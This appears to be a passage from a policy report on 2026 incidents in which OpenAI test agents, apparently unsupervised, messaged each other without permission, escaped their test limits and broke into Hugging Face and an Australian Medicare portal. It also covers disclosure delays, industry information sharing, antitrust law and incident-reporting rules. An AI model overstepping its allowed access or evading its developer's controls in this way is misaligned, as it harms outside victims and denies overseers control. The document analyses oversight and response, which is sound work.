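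OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role within a day of learning of it, and a week later added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it was notifying the owners of such services directly. By 23 July it had also spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson said in a Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard.

The fuller accounts came on 26 August in two reports, one by OpenAI and one by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week the reports came out.

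### Why AI models refused to help the responders

The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what they had done. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet. To get a useful answer, its staff had to submit the attacker's real commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal preparing one.

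Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With its help, the company did in hours what would usually take days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attacker's data and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face said that this isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. A technology company can keep such a model ready at little cost, but a hospital or a small firm may have neither the hardware nor the staff to do so.

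OpenAI's remedy was to add Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, under which it vets defenders who want to use its models for security work. This helps Hugging Face in any future incident, but other victims would need to have applied before their own emergency, because a provider that lifts its filters for anyone who claims to be under attack will soon help attackers too. The developer also decides who qualifies, as with Project Glasswing. And a victim may hesitate to upload its evidence to a company whose own model might have carried out the attack.

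### Advice from the security chiefs

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on 27 July, less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Hundreds of chief information security officers, the executives in charge of protecting their organisations' systems, reviewed it. They drew several lessons from the response:

- After an intrusion, replace credentials en masse.
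- Build systems so that staff can swap a compromised server for a clean copy and don't have to repair it.
- Use AI to reconstruct what happened, because ordinary monitoring and response tools struggle with attacks by agents.
- Treat every AI agent in the organisation as an insider with special privileges, and set strict limits on what it can reach.

The review adds a checklist of actions for the coming week, month and quarter, and warns that nobody has settled who is liable when an agent causes accidental harm. Help Net Security points out that the arrangement between OpenAI and Hugging Face left open who would bear the cost next time.

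This is sensible advice for limiting damage, but most of it is about how a single organisation can protect itself or control its own agents. It would have done little to help Hugging Face work out whose agents it was dealing with. To do that, security chiefs would need a contact at each frontier developer who answers at weekends, and an agreed way to send technical traces without exposing customers' data.

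### The dispute over open models

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, cited the episode when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. It argued that if defenders can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own infrastructure, they are constrained just when they need to act fast. It added that open models also let defenders keep their data private and see how their tools work.

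Members of the alliance and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They argued that openness would improve safety in the long run and strengthen competition.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he disputed that open access necessarily makes safeguards easier or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attack is much easier than defence. He wanted rigorous pre-release testing to determine whether a particular open model raises the risk.

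Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia gains if more organisations run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei has the better general argument, because we can't tell from one helpful use how many harmful uses a model would have. But Nvidia is right about the practical problem, and stronger filters on hosted models could make it worse for any defender who hasn't arranged access.

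The incident is weak evidence for restricting open models, because the agents that broke in ran on closed models that OpenAI was testing on its own machines with some safeguards deliberately switched off. It is equally weak evidence that every dangerous model should be open. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs, and an existing public model was good enough.

### The Australian Medicare portal

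OpenAI found an older case when it reviewed its past tests. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system, and nobody in Australia noticed. Five weeks later, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks that the Hugging Face incident had demonstrated.

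Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. At 2:42 am Australian time on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

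Services Australia's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The agency told the Signals Directorate that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Open Forum's complaint that AI developers and Australia's emergency managers don't know each other looks justified here.

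Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September and criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. The tabled messages show that officials had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

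The second explanation fits the email. OpenAI used a channel for reporting flaws, which suits an outsider who notices a flaw and wants it fixed. But OpenAI's own agent had already exploited this flaw, and the government needed to know that at a much more senior level.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching for incidents and disclosing them. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025, so more old cases may emerge.

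### Comparing the delays

Other organisations have had incidents during testing. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of the tests to April. The table also includes the UK AI Security Institute's own test incident. Blank cells mean the information is unknown.

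| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: 19–20 July | 20 July | From Hugging Face: by 16 July; from OpenAI: by 23 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | | | | 30 July |
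| UK AI Security Institute | | | | | |

Most of the delay in the Hugging Face case came from failures to detect the intrusion and attribute it. OpenAI didn't detect the intrusion until six days after it had ended. Hugging Face detected it much sooner but couldn't attribute it. After OpenAI made the link, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, so there is no sign that it held back the news. In May and June, by contrast, people at OpenAI had detected something, but the warning didn't reach those who needed it.

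In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the email. For about 55 of them, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had detected anything. For at least the last 29, OpenAI knew what had happened and chose not to report it. Attribution was not an obstacle, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face during those weeks, so it had people who could write up an incident.

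Australia was responsible for the delay after 10 September. Its security staff took several days to read the email and confirm the flaw, and the news took several more to reach the prime minister's office. The last few days of delay were at least partly deliberate, as the government was preparing its announcement. That delay is easier to defend than OpenAI's silence, because by then the people responsible for the portal knew about the flaw and could protect the portal.

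Anthropic's delay is harder to judge without a discovery date. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If it found its three cases through a similar search, much of the delay was a failure to detect them. The British institute's row has no dates, so it gives no basis for inferring anything about the institute's delays.

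Hugging Face published its notice with large gaps in its knowledge, and that did more good than a complete account a month later would have done. There are still good reasons to wait before telling a victim, since an early notice may be wrong, cause alarm or give the sender's opponents material for a lawsuit. OpenAI was much quicker to tell Hugging Face, which already knew about its intrusion, than Services Australia, which didn't. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, and Kwon's explanation is believable. But it does show the weakness of letting the company decide whether and when to tell a victim, since a victim who doesn't know about an intrusion can't press for an answer.

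Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and that it would support mandatory disclosure. The week before, after it began monitoring models in real time during training, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny in Australia that week. A breach at a small company in a quieter month would better test the promise.

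## The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers support, set up a channel for developers to warn each other. The channel was already in place in May 2026, when staff at OpenAI first saw test agents exchanging messages without permission. The Forum is an intermediary organisation, but only companies belong to it. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, shaped its rules. In autumn 2026 the same law was central to an argument about how closely rival developers may work together on safety.

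### Six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, a week after President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards (AIwire, *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's mandate was to build trusted ways of passing safety information between companies, governments and civil society. By May 2026 it had built one for its member companies and was still exploring what to share with governments.

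All six members are American companies or belong to one. They do not include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any Chinese developer. No government, university or campaign group takes part in the exchange, and neither does Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out with the Forum what the agreement should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

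The Forum also publishes technical reports on managing severe risks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says the Forum, with the AI Safety Fund, allocated more than $10 million for research. Some of that paid for a test of models' abilities in virology. The figure is for research grants, so it doesn't show what the Forum costs to run.

### How the sharing agreement works

All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer whose coding agent left scripts on other people's machines, belongs to the Forum. Its warning would go through these steps:

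1. Alder decides whether to share the finding. Nothing in the agreement obliges it to.
2. It checks that the finding fits one of three categories.
3. It passes the finding to other members under legal and technical arrangements that protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law.
4. The other members may use the finding only for listed safety and security purposes.

| Category | Examples |
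|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Who might try to break into or manipulate a model, how they would do it, and the technical signs of an attempt |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; a model's ability to act on its own |

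Alder's scripts would probably fall under the third category. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use what they learn for nine purposes: detecting threats, watching for misuse, looking for weaknesses in their own systems, improving safeguards, testing models, training them more safely, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies and preparing incident plans. They may not use a competitor's finding to plan a product launch or win its customers.

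The Forum kept the agreement this narrow to bring together teams working on the same risks and spare them a flood of irrelevant reports. That is sensible, but the rules suit preparation better than a live emergency. The item on incidents covers plans made in advance, and none of the nine uses clearly allows a member to warn an outsider. If a competitor had heard about OpenAI's agents in June, it could have checked its own tests, but it might have needed OpenAI's permission to alert Hugging Face.

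The Forum describes only in general terms how it keeps findings confidential. Its May 2026 brief doesn't specify who inside a company may see a finding, how long it stays secret, or what happens to a member that leaks it.

### The results it claims

The Forum calls its first year "promising". It says that shared information led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms and helped produce practical resources against misuse. The brief gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many findings the six companies exchange, whether all of them contribute, or how long they take to fix problems.

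The Forum has good reason to keep the findings secret, since attackers could use a list of working jailbreaks. But it could publish totals, as Anthropic does on its dashboard of software flaws. These would show whether the exchange was active without revealing the findings.

### No visible part in the 2026 incidents

The Forum had no visible role in the emergencies of June and July. Amazon and Anthropic were both members when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable 5, and jailbreaks are the agreement's first example of what members may share. Amazon's publicly known step was to approach the White House. The agreement would also have covered OpenAI's near misses in May and June.

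Members may have discussed both matters in confidence, so the lack of public statements doesn't show that the Forum did nothing. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, and a company warned in May might have started sooner. This is weak evidence that no useful warning circulated before July.

The Forum's visible contribution came later, when it published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft, which scores a jailbreak from zero to three on nearly the same four questions as the scale Anthropic began after the dispute over Fable 5. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

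The draft gives most weight to how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak scores three on this measure if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. It scores zero if existing tools or models would do just as well, and then a high score for ease of use can't raise the overall rating. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would therefore get the lowest rating.

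A scale like this would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June. But companies that sell models wrote the draft, and it rates a jailbreak as less serious whenever a competitor's model is equally unsafe. The baseline also changes as models improve, so a jailbreak rated highly in 2026 could be rated zero in 2028 while doing the same damage. The Forum responds that a jailbreak rated zero still calls for ordinary security measures.

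### Why sharing a flaw differs from agreeing to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which courts read as covering only unreasonable restraints. The reasoning is that buyers do best when sellers decide separately. If one developer charges too much or sells a carelessly made product, customers can go to another, and each developer knows it. An agreement between developers can take that choice away.

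Courts apply two tests to agreements, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", regardless of their effect. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Suppose Alder sends four competitors a description of the scripts, a way to detect them and the training change that stopped them. Alder shares nothing about prices, customers or plans, and each competitor decides for itself what to do. All five can then sell a safer agent, so competition doesn't suffer.

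In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, concluded that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. The same reasoning applies to Alder's scripts, although they aren't quite a cyber threat because no attacker is involved.

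Suppose Alder also tells its competitors that it will postpone its next agent from October to January. They would then know that they won't have to compete with that product for another three months, and might slow down their own work or raise prices. The Forum's third category carries some of this risk, because a developer that reports a dangerous new capability also reveals how far its research has progressed.

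Suppose finally that all five agree not to release a new agent before January. If the new agents would save 1,000 hospitals $50,000 a month each, three months of delay costs the hospitals $150 million. If releasing in October carries a 10% chance of a $5 billion accident, and waiting removes that risk, the delay prevents $500 million of expected harm. On these figures, the delay leaves society $350 million better off.

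A court that saw this as a bare restriction of output would not do the calculation. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification could save such an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, the $500 million might not count. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

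Courts have reason to be suspicious of the delay. The companies would supply the 10% estimate, and they would also gain from the delay because they could keep selling their existing models and spend less on the race to replace them. A judge would find it hard to tell how much of their caution was sincere.

Antitrust law still leaves two ways for every developer to stop at once. Each can decide on its own to wait, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The government can also order all of them to stop, and companies that obey the same order haven't made an agreement with each other.

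### The autumn argument

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. The first of its three steps, embedded evaluators, needs no agreement between competitors. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. One version is a checkpoint: a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. Companies could also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. (The third step is coordination with other governments, including undemocratic ones.)

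Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and in a footnote he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". But a few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't think the companies needed a waiver, according to a Bloomberg report that Asianet Newsable relayed.

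The two positions are compatible. Lehane was describing talks about safety measures, which the companies can probably hold lawfully if they are careful. Amodei also wanted joint limits on development, which are much closer to the agreement to wait until January. Other requests went further than Lehane's remarks suggest. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

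Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. His predecessor Lina Khan thought that existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

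Stanley Woodward, who now runs that division, also thought the existing law was adequate, but he was more encouraging. He cited the 2014 statement as a precedent and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

Some critics outside government saw the campaign as self-interested. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

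Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has an interest of his own, but his worry is reasonable. If every model had to pass an expensive test, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might go out of business. The rule would have that effect even if the companies' fears about safety are entirely sincere.

The case for acting is that a company lawyer who isn't sure an exchange is lawful will often advise against it, and engineers may then never send a warning that no regulator would have objected to. The Forum's year of preparation suggests that this legal caution also causes delays, although some of that year must have been spent on technical questions.

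But antitrust law explains little of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's early warnings got lost inside the company, and no antitrust waiver would have changed that. OpenAI also delayed reporting the Medicare breach to Services Australia, which is not a competitor.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from antitrust experts without naming them. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another would tolerate an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the contributors and gave no count of their answers, so these opinions are informed but can't show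 what the profession as a whole thinks.

Guidance seems the right remedy for technical warnings. The Justice Department could update the 2014 statement to cover jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and agents that escape their limits, and give examples of what companies should leave out of their warnings. But guidance only explains how the agencies intend to use their own powers. Customers and competitors could still sue, and could recover three times their losses if they won. A judge might find the guidance persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

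### Plans for a private standards body

The developers' talks also produced a plan for a standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September it was working on with Anthropic and Google. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed testing the most powerful systems before release, with industry providing most of the money. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already talking before Amodei's essay appeared.

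The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies hoped to launch their standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody had set out how it would enforce the standards.

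*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same report, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did more. The companies hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment at first, but could later if their models became capable enough.

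The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises it and approves its rules. Without similar supervision, three sellers would write rules that might bind their competitors. The antitrust risk would be fairly low if the body only published tests and left each company to decide what to do with the results. But if its members agreed not to release a model without a certificate, that would be similar to the agreement to wait until January.

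### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Congress was considering a narrower kind of protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust carve-out for AI companies that share information about three subjects:

- loss of control over AI systems
- cyber or biological threats
- attempts by Chinese companies to extract data

The carve-out would give a safe harbour to exchanges much like the Forum's. It would help most against private lawsuits, which guidance can't prevent. Congress took a similar approach in 1998, when it protected companies that shared information about the year 2000 computer problem. As Bloomberg described it, the proposal covers information sharing but not joint delays, so it would not give Amodei the waiver he suggested for limits on development.

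That narrowness makes the proposal easier to defend than a general exemption. Alder could warn its competitors about the scripts with less fear of a lawsuit, while the law would still apply to any deal about release dates. But the wording on loss of control would need care, because a company might describe its whole research programme as relevant to that risk, and the carve-out could then protect an exchange of product plans.

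In September one unnamed person told Bloomberg that the proposed carve-out had become part of the annual defence bill, but there is no public confirmation that it will be in the final text. The House and Senate had each produced a version of the bill by mid-July (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). On 1 December the final text was still open, and lawmakers were circulating possible additions on chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress doesn't pass the carve-out before the new members take their seats in January, the senators will have to introduce it again.

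## Reporting laws, response plans and the US–China channel

The Banks–Schiff proposal would protect companies that choose to share information. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to a public authority. But it's doubtful whether any of these laws covers an event like the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a report helps in an emergency only if somebody can act on it.

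### Three reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53's definitions. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), late changes brought the New York law closer to California's, though New York's reporting deadline is much shorter.

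Both states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
2. Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour don't count.

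A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The EU's AI Act sets reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in Article 73, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had just postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 covers little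 yet.

Article 55 matters more for frontier developers, because it requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the details, and providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply. The code's deadlines depend on the harm, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains in comparing national rules. The Commission has also issued a standard form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose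 AI models*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
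| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; under the code, two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms |
| What the recipient must do | Review the report; send the governor and legislature a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Review the report; consider sending it to the attorney general; write a yearly summary from 2028 | No fixed steps, but the Commission can investigate, and can restrict or recall a model |

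If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. This is a fair concern about final reports, but both states let a developer amend its report later, so the first notice can be short. Starting early also helps because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time the company notices. The article also notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less afraid of filing one.

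Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the office may pass a report to other government bodies after weighing the incident's severity, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate. California's office may do the same. But neither office has to investigate, warn other developers or help contain the incident, and neither law requires the developer to tell the victim.

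New York has one rule that would help in a real emergency. Each large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must give the office a first, second and third contact, so officials would know whom to call at OpenAI, even on a Sunday. The rule doesn't give developers government contacts, so OpenAI would still have had to find out for itself whom to call in Canberra.

### Would the Hugging Face intrusion count?

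The intrusion was probably not a critical safety incident under California's definition unless OpenAI's agents deceived the company. The definition covers stolen weights and loss of control only when they cause death or injury, and nobody died or was injured.

The item on catastrophic risk is a closer match. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, both of which the law lists. But the known damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that only the risk has to be that large, and that any resulting harm counts. That argument seems weak, since the natural reading is that a risk of mass death materialises when many people die.

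That leaves the item on deception, where the answer depends on three facts that reasonable people could judge differently:

- **Whether the agents deceived OpenAI.** They exchanged messages without permission and got past their restrictions. Breaking a rule isn't the same as deceiving someone, so it would matter whether they hid what they were doing.
- **Whether the test exception applies.** OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability, so it meant to draw out attacks. It did not mean to draw out an escape into another company's servers.
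- **Whether catastrophic risk rose.** OpenAI could argue that the agents were only cheating on a test. A regulator could answer that agents able to break into a large technology company could also break into a hospital.

OpenAI's deadline for reporting to California depends on when it "discovered" the incident. If that was 20 July, when it realised that its agents were probably responsible, the report was due by 4 August. If it was 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, the report was due by 20 July.

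New York's law wasn't yet in force. If it had been, and if the events of 5 July had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report them by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report might not have changed anything, because nobody knew that Hugging Face was next and New York's office would only have been required to review it.

In the EU, the code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits best, and it would have run out on 25 July if OpenAI became aware of the incident on 20 July. But it is unclear whether this category covers only attacks on a developer's own systems or also attacks that its model commits elsewhere. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the European market. The Commission also could not enforce Article 55 until 2 August.

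Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because reports there are exempt from the public records law and the yearly summaries will be anonymised. OpenAI had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities by 23 July, but that is not the same as filing a statutory report.

Hugging Face could have filed a report too, since both states accept them from the public. It could have given the date and a description of the attack, but not whether a developer was using the model internally, which is also a question on the form. California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. In July, Hugging Face's report would have come several days before the developer's.

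Another provision of the state laws might have revealed the problem sooner. It requires large developers to send each state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company reporting honestly for the second quarter of 2026 might have mentioned agents that reached the internet without permission. But the duty applies only to assessments the company has carried out, and the people who saw the May messages had not alerted the leaders who later needed to know.

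### The October practices

The practices that NIST published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fit the intrusion much better. Under them, an agent causes an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI) if it significantly oversteps the operator's limits without instruction, even if there is no injury, deception or billion dollars of damage.

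OpenAI had told its agents to attack test targets, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The definition also covers more than hacking. The National Law Review gives examples of agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. An "SI control near-miss" would cover an agent that finds a way out of its test environment and stops there.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

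1. **Prepare.** Give agents as little access as they need, and assume that they will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Hold drills. Start a test only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk.
2. **Detect.** Watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and keep the logs where agents can't change them. Set traps that reveal an agent outside its limits.
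3. **Respond.** Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. Preserve the evidence, including actions that the system blocked. Let people check the main facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family.
4. **Recover.** Rebuild from clean copies, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, make sure that the repair doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.
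5. **Report.** Tell the affected parties and the government, and tell the public where necessary.

The recovery stage is directly relevant to OpenAI's decision to take the compromised service offline on 5 July and resume its cyber tests two days later. If staff had first replayed the agents' actions against the repaired system, they might have noticed that the agents were working together. They would at least have had to record which risks remained and who had accepted them.

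The agencies advise a developer to first notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those who weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The developer should then make any reports the law requires. After that, the agencies ask for voluntary reports of incidents and near misses to CAISSI, the government's testing centre, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since an ordinary cyber report would describe only the damage.

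If OpenAI had followed this advice, which is not binding, it would have notified Services Australia as a victim of the Medicare breach and given it a timeline long before the email of 10 September. ExecutiveGov reports that members of NIST's industry consortium commented on the practices before publication.

The National Law Review expects the practices to matter anyway, because insurers, customers and courts will probably use them to judge whether a company acted reasonably. California could also give them more force, because its emergency office may designate federal guidance as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the guidance is roughly as strict or stricter. A developer that chose this route would break California law if it failed to follow the guidance. The practices would probably need firm deadlines before the state could designate them.

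### Testing agreements and the White House Accord

The federal government's closest working relationship with developers is through CAISI. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The centre has since tested models and their safeguards, and ExecutiveGov reports that the October practices draw on this experience.

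In an emergency, these agreements would be useful mainly because the centre's staff know the models and the companies' engineers, so they could help to judge quickly whether a reported flaw was serious. But an agreement to test a model doesn't oblige anyone to respond outside working hours, and NIST, the centre's parent agency, can't order a company to shut anything down. Commerce imposed its order in June even though the centre had already examined Fable 5's safeguards.

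On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

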